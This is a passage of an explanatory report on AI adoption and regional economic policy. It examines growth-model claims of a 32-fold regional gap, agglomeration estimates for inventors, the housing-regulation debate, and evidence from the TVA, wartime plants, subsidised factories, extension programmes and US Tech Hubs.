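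Starting early may bring some advantage. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when it compared people doing the same kinds of task, and 4 points after it also controlled for country, type of use and choice of model. Practice could explain the gap, but the sample leaves out people who tried Claude and gave up, and the early users may always have been better at using it. The success ratings also came from Claude itself. Even if practice explains the whole gap, a region that starts a year late could presumably close it by practising.

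On balance, AI at work still seems to reward skill, especially experience and judgement, and to that extent it resembles the PC. The evidence is much weaker than it was for the PC, because it consists of surveys, conversation records and data on one company's staff, and nearly all of it comes from a firm that sells AI.

### What AI use has done to local pay and jobs

Reverse causation is a problem here too. The staggered rollout of broadband in Norway gave researchers a way to deal with it, but chatbots had no such rollout within the United States, where anyone with an internet connection could start using one on the day it came out. Researchers can compare places whose industries suit AI with places whose industries don't, but those industries may be growing or shrinking for other reasons.

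Some research on earlier forms of automation did measure employment. Batabyal, Kourtit and Nijkamp (2024) summarise two such studies in *Artificial Intelligence Based Technologies and Economic Growth in a Creative Region*. In 2022, Daron Acemoglu, Autor and others used data on individual workplaces and found signs that AI was replacing some labour, but the effect was still very small in the industries and occupations most exposed to it. In 2020, Nancey Green Leigh and her co-authors found that robots had increased manufacturing employment in American metropolitan areas. Both studies are too old to show much about the AI agents that firms use now.

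### The claim of a 32-fold gap

Batabyal and colleagues' paper is also the source of a far more dramatic claim in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The article gives a hypothetical example in which the San Francisco Bay Area invests twice as much as Seattle in AI and in training its creative workers, and this "small initial gap" leads to a 32-fold difference in long-run output per creative worker. The 32-fold figure comes from a model of economic growth, and the paper contains no data on San Francisco, Seattle or anywhere else.

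In the model, each region's output depends on three things:

output = A^(1/3) × S^(1/2) × W^(1/6)

A is the region's stock of AI technology, S is the skills of its creative workers, and W is the number of those workers, adjusted for general knowledge. Every year the region invests a fixed share of its output in A and another in S, while part of the existing stock wears out. The leading region's shares are both permanently twice as large as the other region's, and the regions are otherwise identical.

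In the long run, a region's AI per worker settles at a level proportional to its investment share multiplied by its output per worker, and so do its skills. Call the ratio of output per worker between the two regions R. The leading region has twice the investment share and R times the output, so it ends up with 2R times as much AI and 2R times as much skill. Putting these into the output equation gives:

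R = (2R)^(1/3) × (2R)^(1/2) = (2R)^(5/6)

The only positive solution is R = 2^5, or 32. The article's other striking figure, a 64-fold gap in skills, is just 2R.

The result is so large because the exponents on AI and skills add up to 5/6. Extra investment raises output, which pays for more investment, and the process fades very slowly when the exponents add up to nearly 1. The same doubling gives very different answers with other exponents:

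| Exponent on AI | Exponent on skills | Long-run gap in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1/5 | 1.6-fold |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 4-fold |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 32-fold |
| 1/3 | 3/5 | 16,384-fold |

Batabyal and colleagues chose 1/3 and 1/2 to make the formulas easy to solve and interpret. They did not estimate these values, and they state that their aim was theoretical.

The model also takes a very long time to reach its long-run result. Suppose both regions start level, and growth in general knowledge, growth in the workforce and depreciation of existing stocks add up to 9 per cent a year. The leading region is then about 1.9 times ahead after ten years, 3.9 times after 25 and 18 times after a century. Because the model does not cover where people choose to live, no creative worker would move to the richer region because of this gap during that century. Yet San Jose, which pays only about twice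 the average, has drawn engineers from all over the world.

The equations are not specific to AI either. Growth models commonly treat ordinary machinery the same way, so replacing "AI" with "tractors" would produce the same 32-fold gap.

A later model by Batabyal and Beladi (2025), in *Differential Investment in an AI-Based Technology and Economic Growth*, goes further and predicts a gap that widens at an increasing rate. This prediction requires output to rise more than in proportion to the stock of AI, meaning the exponent on AI is above 1. The stock of AI then becomes infinite in a finite time. With a starting stock of 1, an exponent of 1.5 and a fifth of output invested in AI, this takes ten years. If the exponent is below 1, the gap eventually stops widening.

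The phrase "small initial gap" is the most misleading part of the 32-fold claim. In the model, the gap comes from one region investing twice as large a share of its output as the other, which is a large and permanent difference. Two regions that invest the same shares end up with the same output per worker in the model, however far ahead one of them started.

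## Whether spreading innovation lowers national output

A government that wants to narrow the gaps between regions might pay for more AI research in lagging places, but many of the researchers would come from large clusters. If inventors produce more when others in their field work nearby, those who leave may become less productive, and the country could end up with fewer inventions.

### Why concentration raises the total

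Suppose that each inventor in a cluster of n people produces n^a patents a year, where a is the elasticity of output with respect to cluster size. The whole cluster then produces:

n × n^a = n^(1 + a)

When *a* is above zero, doubling the number of inventors in a cluster more than doubles its patents, so a country would get the most patents by putting all its inventors in one place and the fewest by spreading them evenly.

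Moretti's original estimate of a was 0.0676. With that value, a cluster of 100 inventors produces 136.5 patents and a cluster of 10 produces 11.7, or 148.2 in total. Two clusters of 55 produce 144.2, which is 2.7 per cent less. If a is zero, the 110 inventors produce 110 patents wherever they live.

Most of that loss comes from the fall in the movers' own output. An inventor who moves from the cluster of 100 to the cluster of 10 goes from 1.37 patents a year to 1.18. The 99 people she leaves behind together produce about 0.09 fewer patents a year, and the 10 she joins together produce about 0.08 more.

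A worker who would produce less in a smaller cluster already has a reason to stay in the large one, because employers there can pay her more. Her pay does not reflect her effect on her neighbours' output, but that effect is nearly the same in both places. *Jobs for the Heartland* (Austin, Glaeser and Summers, 2018) makes a similar point about agglomeration in general. New York and Appalachia might both benefit from more skilled residents, but that does not show which way a government should move them.

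### The national cost in patents

Moretti calculated how many patents American inventors would have produced in 2007 if every city had the same number of inventors in each field. The total was about 11 per cent lower, with losses of 15 per cent in semiconductors and 13 per cent in computer science.

Computer scientists in the Bay Area would have produced 23 per cent fewer patents each, and those in Memphis 23 per cent more. The two groups together would have produced fewer patents, because far more inventors live in the Bay Area.

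Moretti meant full equality as a benchmark, not a policy. He held everything else constant, including house prices and congestion. His result is an 11 per cent fall in patents, which does not imply an equal fall in national income.

In a footnote, Moretti estimated that moving every cluster half way towards the average would reduce patents by only 2.5 per cent. This figure seems too low, so it may understate the loss from modest redistribution. In the two-cluster example, moving half way, to clusters of 77.5 and 32.5, already causes 2.1 of the 2.7 per cent loss from full equalisation. The first moves lose the most because the gap between the clusters is widest at the start.

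The likely cause is Moretti's formula, which multiplies the change in each cluster's output per inventor by the cluster's original size. This gives the right total when all clusters end up equal, but in a half-way case it counts the people who moved as if they were still in the cluster they left. In the example, it would give a loss of 0.9 per cent instead of 2.1. The true national loss from going half way is therefore probably well over half of the 11 per cent, if the elasticity is right.

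Wiebe redid the national calculation with three corrections. First, Moretti had estimated the elasticity for the top 10 per cent of inventors but applied it to counts of all inventors. Second, Moretti had measured each cluster as a share of the country's inventors, which is always below one. Raising a number below one to a higher power makes it smaller (0.1 to the power 0.07 is 0.85, but to the power 0.2 it is 0.63), so a stronger clustering effect reduced output in his calculation. Third, Wiebe used his own estimates of how the elasticity rises with cluster size.

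The table shows the percentage of patents that would be lost if all clusters in a field were the same size. The last two rows use Poisson regression, and the bottom row weights each patent by its citations.

| Calculation | Top inventors, same elasticity everywhere | Top inventors, elasticity varies with cluster size | All inventors, elasticity varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti | 11.2% | 12.4% | not estimated |
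| Wiebe, number of patents | 9.2% | 35.1% | 22.1% |
| Wiebe, number of patents (Poisson) | 17.8% | 44.9% | 32.0% |
| Wiebe, patents weighted by citations (Poisson) | 13.1% | 24.1% | 12.2% |

Allowing the elasticity to vary makes the losses much larger, but adjusting for patent quality reduces them, because patents from large clusters receive fewer citations each. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe concludes that the quality-adjusted loss is similar to Moretti's original figure. Two of his three estimates are similar to it, but the third is about twice as large.

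Every figure in the table depends on the assumption that larger clusters increase output, but Wiebe's corrected tests found no evidence that they do. If the true elasticity is zero, spreading inventors out would neither reduce the number of patents nor raise patents per inventor, so the case for a new cluster would have to rest on the jobs and income it brought.

Spreading inventors out probably causes some national loss, since Murata and Nakajima found that local inventors patent more after a top inventor arrives. The evidence cannot show whether that loss is closer to 1 per cent or 20.

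### Reasons to help lagging places anyway

A government might accept some loss of patents in exchange for more jobs in places where many people are out of work. In 2016 more than 35 per cent of men aged 25 to 54 in Flint, Michigan, had no job, compared with 5 per cent in Alexandria, Virginia. Austin and colleagues argue that a new job does more good in a place like Flint, because the person who fills it is more likely to have been out of work.

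Austin and colleagues measured how joblessness responded to three outside influences on the demand for workers: national trends in each state's industries, competition from Chinese imports, and military spending. The response to each was larger in places where joblessness had long been high, although the difference for military spending was not statistically significant. They call their results "far from definitive".

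They also estimated what a jobless person costs everyone else, through lost taxes, benefit payments and the burden on family and friends. The cost was between 0.21 and 0.36 times the typical wage of a low-paid worker. If that wage is $25,000, each jobless person who finds work saves others $5,250 to $9,000 a year. Suppose 100 new jobs would put 60 jobless people into work in Flint but only 20 in Alexandria. Creating the jobs in Flint would then save everyone else $210,000 to $360,000 more each year than creating them in Alexandria.

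That is an argument for jobs in general, not for technology clusters. The policies Austin and colleagues discuss are mostly wage subsidies and changes to benefits. For instance, people on housing vouchers or food stamps lose about 30 cents of support for each extra dollar they earn, and the government could reduce this to 20 cents in places where more people would respond by taking a job.

Their summary, *Saving the Heartland* (2018), ranks this as the best justification for place-based policy, meaning public spending directed at a location, with fairness between places second and agglomeration last. Fairness ranks lower partly because location is a poor guide to income, so money sent to a poor place can easily end up with its better-off residents. The state where people live explains only 1.1 per cent of the variation in Americans' incomes, and much smaller areas explain 6.6 per cent.

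Americans now move much less than they did when economists argued that people in places without jobs could go elsewhere. At least 6 per cent changed county every year between 1950 and 1992, but no more than 3.9 per cent have done so in any year since 2008. Housing vouchers are hard to take across state lines, and workers in occupations that need a state licence are 36 per cent less likely to move between states than comparable workers. The men who do move tend to be better educated than those who stay, so migration may help the movers but leave their home towns with fewer skilled people.

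Low migration may also waste talent. Moretti's calculation only relocates existing inventors, but a lagging place may also have people who could have become inventors if they had moved to a city with more opportunity. If five such people joined the cluster of 10 in the example, its output would rise from 11.7 patents to 18.0 without reducing the output of the cluster of 100. This is a good reason to fund training and research posts for people already living in a lagging place, but none of these studies estimates how many potential inventors this funding would reach.

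Finally, a cluster may need a minimum size before it can grow without help, because engineers and employers may each avoid a town that has few of the other. Temporary support could bring in enough of both for growth to continue after the support ends, but a small programme might spend its money without any lasting effect.

Wiebe's estimates fit the idea of a minimum cluster size, since the elasticity was close to zero in the smallest quarter of clusters and much higher in large ones. But Moretti cites his earlier work with Patrick Kline on counties around the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power and development agency. They found a similar elasticity for manufacturing in sparse and dense counties. The evidence for a minimum size is therefore mixed, even if Wiebe's elasticities are causal.

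### Growth centres

A government that wants the benefits of concentration but also wants to help lagging places could build a few new clusters instead of spreading money thinly. *The Case for Growth Centers* (Atkinson, Muro and Whiton, 2019) proposed that the US government choose eight to ten metropolitan areas far from existing technology hubs and support them for ten years. Each would receive up to $700 million a year for research and development, plus funding for training, tax and regulatory benefits, and help with business finance and land. Supporting ten areas would cost about $100 billion over the decade.

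The two-cluster formula shows why subsidising a few places lowers national output less than subsidising many. Suppose a country has one cluster of 100 inventors and three of 10, and a subsidy persuades 30 inventors to leave the large one. If 10 go to each small cluster, total output falls by 2.8 per cent. If all 30 go to one small cluster, it falls by 2.1 per cent. The resulting cluster of 40 is also more likely than a cluster of 20 to pass any minimum size, although the other two places get nothing.

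Atkinson and colleagues argue that the market will not create these centres on its own. They found that Boston, San Francisco, San Jose, Seattle and San Diego accounted for more than 90 per cent of job growth between 2005 and 2017 in the 13 industries that rely most on research and technical skills.

They also deny that growth centres would lower national output. They argue that firms that find the leading hubs too expensive often expand in Bangalore or Vancouver, because the United States has too few strong, cheaper hubs. If a laboratory that would have gone abroad opens in Indianapolis instead, it adds to American output without anyone having to leave San Francisco. The strength of this argument depends on how many of the new jobs would otherwise have gone abroad, since a subsidy would also attract firms that had planned to expand in California.

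Places would compete for the funding, and an independent body would choose those best prepared to grow. Atkinson and colleagues identified 35 possible candidates in at least 19 states. They answer the objection that governments are bad at picking winners by arguing that federal support helped Boston, the Bay Area and North Carolina's Research Triangle reach critical mass. These examples show that public money can help a cluster grow, but they do not show how often it does, because all three places succeeded.

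The competition would also tend to pass over the places with the fewest jobs. In Axios' *Kick-starting tech hubs beyond the usual-suspect cities* (2019), Mark Muro, who co-wrote the proposal, said it was "not an attempt to put 300 troubled places on a Silicon Valley pathway". He and his co-authors expect nearby towns to benefit through commuting and local suppliers. But a government that accepted Austin and colleagues' argument would start with places like Flint, even though a self-sustaining technology industry would be the aim of starting with places that already had much of what it needs.

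Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson called for public science funding to create new technology hubs in their 2019 book *Jump-Starting America*. Moretti cites it as one of many proposals for struggling regions. He describes a conflict between equity and efficiency in such policies, though he does not reject them, because attracting technology firms to places without any might narrow earnings gaps while reducing the country's total innovation.

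### More housing in productive cities

Some economists would rather help people move to rich places than bring technology to poor ones. Hsieh and Moretti (2019), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, estimated that limits on housebuilding in productive cities had lowered American economic growth by 36 per cent between 1964 and 2009. In their main example, if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had relaxed their building rules to the level of the median city, more workers could have afforded to live there and national output in 2009 would have been 3.7 per cent higher.

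In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation* that Hsieh and Moretti's growth rates did not match their totals. Compounded over 45 years, the extra growth implied a gain of about 14 per cent rather than 3.7 per cent. They accepted the correction.

In a later comment in the journal that published the study, Greaney (2026) reported that he could not reproduce the result and that the experiment would lower output instead. He traced the difference to errors in the computer code. He also found that the model's results changed with the units used to count people.

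The cause was the model's equation for house prices:

price = constant × L^γ

L is the number of workers in a city, and γ measures how steeply prices rise as the city grows. Relaxing the building rules means lowering γ. Suppose a city has 5 million of the country's 100 million workers and a monthly rent of $2,000, and γ falls from 0.8 to 0.5. These are the new rents before anyone moves:

| How the model counts workers | Value of L | New rent |
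|---|---|---|
| In thousands | 5,000 | $155 |
| In millions | 5 | $1,234 |
| As a share of the national workforce | 0.05 | $4,913 |

Hsieh and Moretti set the national population to one, so every city's population was a fraction. Lowering γ then made housing more expensive, because a fraction raised to a smaller power gets bigger. Greaney fixed the problem by linking house prices to a city's population growth since 1970, which is the same whatever unit population is measured in. With this change, relaxing the rules raised output, but only by about 0.02 per cent.

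Hsieh replied that Greaney had ignored general equilibrium effects, the knock-on changes in pay and prices across the economy, and that once these were included the choice of units did not matter. Salim Furth notes in Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* that this reply does not address the coding errors. Takahashi (2025), in lecture slides on the dispute, works through the algebra with pay, prices and location choices adjusting, and finds that the units still matter unless γ is the same in every city. On this point Greaney appears to be right, and neither 3.7 per cent nor 36 per cent is a reliable guide to policy.

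The figure of 0.02 per cent is not a good estimate of the benefits of housing either. In the model, land for business is fixed, so each extra worker lowers pay slightly in the city she joins and raises it in the city she leaves. As Furth explains, these changes nearly cancel out. The model contains no agglomeration gains, although Moretti tried to measure them in his patent study. If workers do become more productive in larger places, the benefit of letting more people in would be greater than the model's estimate.

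Rougher estimates fall between the two extremes. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The YIMBY Napkin*, Caplan multiplied the likely pay gain per mover by the number of likely movers and got about 0.8 per cent of national output. ("YIMBY", or "yes in my backyard", is the slogan of people who want more housebuilding.) He assumed that a 5 per cent pay rise would lead 1 per cent of workers to move, and his result is proportional to that guess.

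The Volokh Conspiracy's *Controversy Over an Important Article Finding Large Negative Effects of Zoning* cites a study by Gilles Duranton and Diego Puga that avoids the problems Greaney identified and also finds large costs from building limits. Furth thinks that study is better but still too optimistic, because the next people to move to the Bay Area would probably be less specialised in technology than those already there. Card and colleagues' finding that about half of local pay gaps come from the workers themselves supports his caution.

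Economists also disagree about how much building rules matter for house prices. *Response to Furth (2025)*, by Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), defends their earlier call to reconsider the usual view that regulation drives differences between cities' housing markets. Furth had rejected that call. If Louie, Mondragon and Wieland are right, relaxing the rules in San Francisco would bring in fewer people than Hsieh and Moretti expected.

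More housing in rich cities still has an advantage over subsidies to move inventors, because it lets people go where they expect to do best. It would also let low-paid workers in those cities keep more of their pay. But it does little for a jobless man in Flint who will not or cannot leave, and it may draw away his better-educated neighbours. A government could reasonably relax building rules and also fund jobs elsewhere, since relaxing the rules costs it little.

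### Using a technology without moving its inventors

The conflict between spreading and concentrating innovation is much weaker when a programme helps people use a technology. A hospital in Mississippi that starts using AI to read scans does not take a researcher away from San Francisco. In the formula, the number of inventors in each cluster stays the same, so total patents do not fall, whatever the value of a. New customers might also bring AI companies more money for research.

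An AI-readiness programme can lower national output by paying for things that are worth less than they cost. If a government spends $50,000 on software that raises a firm's output by $30,000, the country is $20,000 worse off. This is more likely where firms lack workers who can use the software well, as with PCs in Beaudry and colleagues' model.

Some projects also need scarce specialists. A programme that drew AI engineers from a large cluster to set up software in a lagging place might slightly reduce their output. Teaching local nurses or bookkeepers to use AI avoids that loss. A new AI research laboratory in the same town would face the full trade-off between spreading innovation and maximising national output, unless it trained local people who would not otherwise have become researchers or hired people who would otherwise have worked abroad.

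## What earlier programmes for lagging places achieved

Some earlier programmes to raise incomes in lagging places are old enough for economists to study which effects lasted after funding ended. Governments built infrastructure or factories, paid companies to move in, or taught local farms and firms better methods. AI-readiness programmes most resemble the teaching programmes, but the best evidence is on construction.

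### Dams and roads in the Tennessee Valley

In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, to modernise 163 counties in Tennessee and nearby states. The region was among the poorest in the country. About 61 per cent of its workers farmed and fewer than 8 per cent had factory jobs. The TVA built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal, and sold electricity mostly within the region. It also supplied cheap fertiliser and gave local governments expert advice.

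The federal government spent about $20 billion (in 2000 dollars) on the TVA between 1934 and 2000, nearly three-quarters of it between 1940 and 1958. In the early 1950s the subsidy was worth about 10 per cent of a typical household's income. In 1959 Congress made the power system pay for itself, and the subsidy shrank to almost nothing.

Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, used that change to test whether the gains would outlast the money. President Roosevelt had wanted the TVA to be the first of many such authorities, but bills to create others failed in 1937 and 1945 because of disputes in Washington. To estimate how the region would have done without the TVA, Kline and Moretti compared its counties with counties in six of the regions that missed out, with similar counties in the South, and with similar counties in the whole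 country. Before most of the money arrived, the TVA counties had grown at about the same rate as all three groups, after allowing for differences in their starting conditions.

The table shows how much faster or slower jobs grew per decade in the TVA counties than in the comparison counties. The ranges cover all three comparisons.

| | 1940–1960, large subsidies | 1960–2000, small subsidies |
|---|---|---|
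| Farm jobs | 11 to 12 points faster | 13 to 16 points slower |
| Factory jobs | 10 to 12 points faster | 3 to 4 points faster |

The farm gains disappeared once the subsidies ended, while factory jobs kept growing faster than elsewhere for another forty years. Kline and Moretti attribute the continued growth to agglomeration in manufacturing, which preserved the region's advantage as the original dams and roads aged. Farms seem to benefit little from having other farms nearby.

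Factory wages hardly rose relative to those in other places, probably because many people were willing to leave farms or move to the area for the jobs. Family incomes seem to have risen anyway, because factory work paid more than farm work.

It is less clear which part of the programme produced the gains. Kline and Moretti cite a study by Kitchens, who found that TVA electricity contracts had only a limited effect on manufacturing output. Cheap power may therefore explain only part of the gains.

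### Why the rest of the country did not gain from the TVA's spillovers

Factories attracted to the Tennessee Valley might have come from elsewhere, so Kline and Moretti used a model of the national economy to estimate the programme's effect on the whole country. They found that the roads, canal and power raised national manufacturing productivity by 0.3 per cent by making the Valley's factories more productive. The factories' effects on one another's productivity added nothing to the national total, because other regions lost as much as the Valley gained.

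Suppose a factory worker produces $50,000 a year in both Tennessee and Ohio, and each extra worker raises the total output of others nearby by a tenth of that. If one worker moves from Ohio to Tennessee, her new neighbours produce $5,000 more and her old ones $5,000 less. The country gains only if an extra worker raises others' output more in Tennessee. If the effect there were a fifth, the move would add $10,000 in Tennessee and cost $5,000 in Ohio. Kline and Moretti found a similar elasticity in sparse and dense counties, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

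In the earlier two-cluster formula, output falls when inventors spread out, because the formula assumes that each inventor produces more in the larger cluster. In Kline and Moretti's model, however, firms in crowded places have less land per worker. This cancels the advantage of size, so output per worker is the same wherever wages are the same.

Their result weakens the "big push" argument, which applies the idea of a minimum cluster size to a whole region. If the elasticity is the same everywhere, there is no such minimum, and the extra factory jobs should slowly disappear as the infrastructure wears out. Forty years of faster growth could then be a long adjustment rather than a permanent change.

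Kline and Moretti put the TVA's long-run benefits at $23.8 billion and its costs at $17.3 billion. The whole surplus came from the infrastructure. They caution that this surplus probably depended on conditions when the programme began, and a region that already has roads and electricity would presumably gain less from more of them. These national figures depend on their model, so they are less certain than the comparison of counties.

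### Factories built for the Second World War

Garin later studied factories that the government built during the war. Most war production took place in existing plants, but military planners wanted some new plants outside the few crowded industrial cities to avoid relying on them too heavily. Companies did not want to pay for enormous factories in places where they might be worthless in peacetime, so the government paid. Officers chose sites quickly, often because suitable land happened to be available. Ford built a bomber plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, on land where Henry Ford had run a charitable farm camp.

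Garin and Rothbaum (2024) used this haphazard process as a natural experiment in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*. They studied 90 counties where the government built new plants costing at least $10 million, or about $150 million in 2020 dollars. They compared these with 1,400 other counties, allowing for differences in population, and left out the 100 counties with the most factory workers. The two groups had similar pay, industry and education before the war.

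By 1970 the counties with plants had 30 per cent more factory jobs and 20 per cent more people than the comparison counties, and their median family income was 7 to 8 per cent higher. Manufacturing production workers there earned about 10 per cent more for most of the rest of the century. By 1990 manufacturing's share of local jobs was no longer unusually large, but the counties still had more people.

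Changes in who lived there could explain some of that rise, so Garin and Rothbaum also followed the original residents. They used tax returns from 1969 to 1984 for men born in these counties in the 18 years before the war, wherever they later lived. These men earned about $1,200 a year more than men born in the comparison counties, or 2.5 per cent. Those from the poorest families gained about $1,800, and those with the best-paid parents gained nothing. Women's own earnings did not rise.

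The benefit went to men who stayed in the county where they were born. Men who were younger when the plant opened did not gain more, which suggests that growing up in a richer place mattered less than having better-paid jobs nearby as an adult. Men born in neighbouring counties gained about as much, perhaps because they could commute.

The government spent about $60 billion on the plants in the 90 counties. Garin and Rothbaum calculate that the 1.2 million men in their study earned about $29 billion more over twenty years. That figure leaves out the first two decades after the war, people of other ages and the neighbouring counties, so Garin and Rothbaum think it highly plausible that the total gain exceeded the cost, even without counting the value of the weapons. The government also recovered some of the money by selling plants, typically for about 40 per cent of what they had cost to build.

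The plants also brought new kinds of work. Autor and colleagues found that in 1950 the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties with plants than in similar counties, and the gap was about twice as large within manufacturing. There had been no gap in 1940. This is some of the best evidence that a government can create new work in a chosen place. But the pay premium on new work is far too small to explain the rise in local pay, so nearly all of that rise must have come from ordinary factory jobs.

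Earlier research on wartime spending was less encouraging. Garin and Rothbaum cite Fishback and Cullen, who found that places with more war contracts per person gained population but not economic activity per person. They also cite Jaworski, who found no lasting growth in manufacturing from wartime investment in the South. These studies measured different kinds of spending, including money for existing plants. When Garin and Rothbaum looked only at the South, they still found gains from large new plants.

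The main doubt is whether a government could repeat this. After the war, American factories had little foreign competition, needed many workers without much training and often had strong unions. A modern factory may employ few people and require a degree for many of its jobs. The study also cannot show whether the country as a whole gained, because companies that bought the wartime plants cheaply might otherwise have built new ones in the big cities.

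### Paying large companies to move in

American states and cities now mostly try to attract private companies. Greenville-Spartanburg in South Carolina offered BMW $115 million in subsidies for a car plant. Local officials expected the plant to employ 2,000 people and create another 2,000 jobs elsewhere. This is a higher multiplier than Bartik and Sotherland later estimated for a typical new job.

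The effect of such a plant is hard to measure because companies choose places that are already likely to do well. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) addressed this problem with "Million Dollar Plants", a regular feature in the magazine *Site Selection* that reported where a large plant had gone and usually which counties had narrowly lost. The paper used the losing counties to estimate what might have happened in the winning county without the plant.

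The researchers studied 47 openings, mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s. They compared the total factor productivity of existing factories in the winning and losing counties, which had followed similar trends for the seven years before the opening. Five years after it, productivity was 12 per cent higher in the winning counties. The gain was larger for factories in industries that often hired the same workers as the new plant or used similar technology. Buying from the new plant or selling to it made little difference.

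The gains were also very uneven, and productivity fell in some counties. Wages rose across the winning counties, so a factory with little in common with the new plant could face higher costs without becoming more productive.

Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the same openings in *Propagation and Amplification of Local Productivity Spillovers* and estimated a local gain of 4 per cent. That is an average over the years after the opening, whereas the original study's 12 per cent measures the effect after five years of growth. The original study's comparable estimate was 4.8 per cent. The benefit was strong within 50 miles and had disappeared beyond 100.

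Other researchers question whether the losing counties are a fair comparison. About 65 per cent of the winners were in the South, against about 45 per cent of the losers, so anything else that helped southern factories after the openings could look like an effect of the new plants. *Identifying The Local Economic Development Effects Of Million Dollar Facilities*, in *Economic Inquiry*, compared winners with similar counties close by and found that the choice of comparison changed the results. Its preferred estimates show a modest rise in new economic activity, which did not bring in enough revenue to improve county finances.

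*Agglomeration Spillovers and Persistence* (2022), a Census Bureau working paper, also compares winning counties with similar ones and reports little evidence that the average heavily subsidised plant made its neighbours more productive. Twenty years later, manufacturing made up a somewhat larger share of the winning counties' economies, but not because new factories had opened.

The evidence on pay conflicts too. Giroud and colleagues found that wages at existing factories in the winning counties rose by 3.7 per cent. Garin and Rothbaum found no change in average manufacturing pay across the whole county, although the number of factory jobs rose. Either way, these plants raised local pay much less than the wartime ones did.

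Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, report that the average subsidy negotiated with a single company is $178 million. Winning a deal raised local employment in the company's industry by about 1,500 jobs, at roughly $119,000 a job, but they found no strong evidence that it made the wider local economy grow faster. Poor places offer more money per job, but companies tend to choose richer, more urban places.

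The national effect of a new plant depends on where it opens. Giroud and colleagues found that an opening also raised productivity by about 2 per cent at distant factories whose parent company had another factory near the new plant. Knowledge spreads between technology clusters through the same kind of link within companies. In the study's model, a new plant helps local factories more in a less developed region, because they have more to learn. But companies there have fewer connections elsewhere, so the country gains more when the plant opens in a developed region. This is another version of the trade-off between helping lagging places and raising national output.

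### Teaching farms and firms to use new methods

The oldest American attempt to spread technology by teaching was in farming. Land-grant colleges developed better seeds and methods, and advisers based in farming counties, called extension agents, showed farmers how to use them. *Technology in Both Lagging and Leading Regions*, an extract from a longer study of regional development, credits the colleges with a huge role in spreading farm and mechanical technology, especially in the South. It also cites Kantor and Whalley, who found that the colleges' effect weakened over time. Telephones and cars may have made it less important to live near a college. By the same reasoning, a local AI centre may matter less when anyone can find instructions online, unless people need help in person to apply them.

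The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of US centres funded partly by the federal government, gives similar advice to small and medium-sized manufacturers. A 1999 study by the economist Ronald Jarmin found that between 1987 and 1992, output per worker grew by 3.4 to 16 per cent more at factories that used manufacturing extension services than at those that did not. The range is wide, and the managers who asked for advice may already have been trying to improve.

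A randomised trial avoids that problem. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues chose some large textile factories in India by lottery and gave them free help from management consultants. The consultants spent months there, introducing routines such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by about 17 per cent in the first year. The trial covered fewer than 30 factories, but it shows that intensive advice can raise productivity where managers don't already use such routines.

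AI can give advice far more cheaply, and Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested whether such advice helps small businesses. They gave a random group of owners in Kenya an AI adviser, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that answered questions over WhatsApp. On average it had no detectable effect on sales and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15 per cent better with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse.

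The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. An owner who understood the business well might pick out the one useful idea in five, while a struggling owner might cut prices or buy advertising that the shop could not afford. Newer models than GPT-4 probably give better advice, but the owner still has to decide what to do with it.

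The Kenyan result suggests that AI-readiness programmes could widen the gap between strong and weak firms by giving them all the same tool. This fits the evidence that computers and broadband most helped people who already had the matching skills. In Kenya the relevant skill was business judgement, which a course on using AI would not necessarily teach.

*Technology in Both Lagging and Leading Regions* describes a similar pattern in Brazil, Senegal and Vietnam, where firms that traded with multinational companies tended to use more advanced technology. Firms in lagging regions were less likely to have such contacts, and the contacts alone did not close the technology gap. The paper concludes that subsidising research in poorer regions is likely to be "pushing on a string" unless those places also have capable managers, skilled workers and finance. For poor farming areas, it recommends basic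 farm research combined with extension, training, finance and help with selling. For areas with a few factories, it recommends help to improve management and equipment.

### Tech Hubs and Regional Innovation Engines

The United States has recently returned to place-based policy on a large scale. According to Garin and Rothbaum, the Congress of 2021 and 2022 authorised $80 billion for industrial investment in particular places. Two programmes from that period resemble the growth centres that Atkinson and colleagues proposed.

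The Economic Development Administration, part of the Commerce Department, runs the Tech Hubs programme, which supports groups of companies, universities and local governments working on a chosen technology. It named 31 hubs in 2023 and in July 2024 gave 12 of them a total of $504 million, an average of $42 million each. Congress had authorised $10 billion over five years but provided only a small part of it. In January 2025 the department announced $210 million for six more hubs. It withdrew those awards in May, under a new administration, and said it would hold a new competition.

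The National Science Foundation's Regional Innovation Engines combine research, training and help for new companies. The foundation chose the first ten in January 2024. Each started with up to $15 million for two years and could receive up to $160 million over ten years.

These programmes are too young to have shown any lasting effect on local incomes. Kline and Moretti needed data from forty years after the TVA's subsidies ended to separate its lasting gains from its temporary ones. Early figures on jobs created or private money raised would not show what the funding achieved, because the hubs won it by showing that they were likely to succeed. Comparing the hubs with groups that narrowly missed out, like the earlier comparison with runner-up counties, would be more informative.

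### Scale, duration and fit

The new programmes are small compared with the earlier ones, as the table of public money per local resident shows. The figures for wartime plants are in 2020 dollars and those for the TVA are in 2000 dollars. The last row is based on an assumed regional population of one million.

| Programme | Public money per resident |
|---|---|
| Wartime plants, quarter of counties with the most spending per head | $16,700 in total |
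| Wartime plants, second quarter | $4,100 in total |
| Wartime plants, third quarter | $1,200 in total |
| Wartime plants, lowest quarter | $300 in total |
| TVA, 1950–1955 | about $150 a year |
| Regional Innovation Engine at full funding | $16 a year for ten years |

Among the wartime plants, the effects were by far the largest in the top quarter. In a separate test, Garin and Rothbaum found no detectable effect from plants costing between $1 million and $10 million. They say they cannot tell whether a programme achieves nothing below a certain size, or whether each dollar had about the same effect and the small plants' effects were too small to measure.

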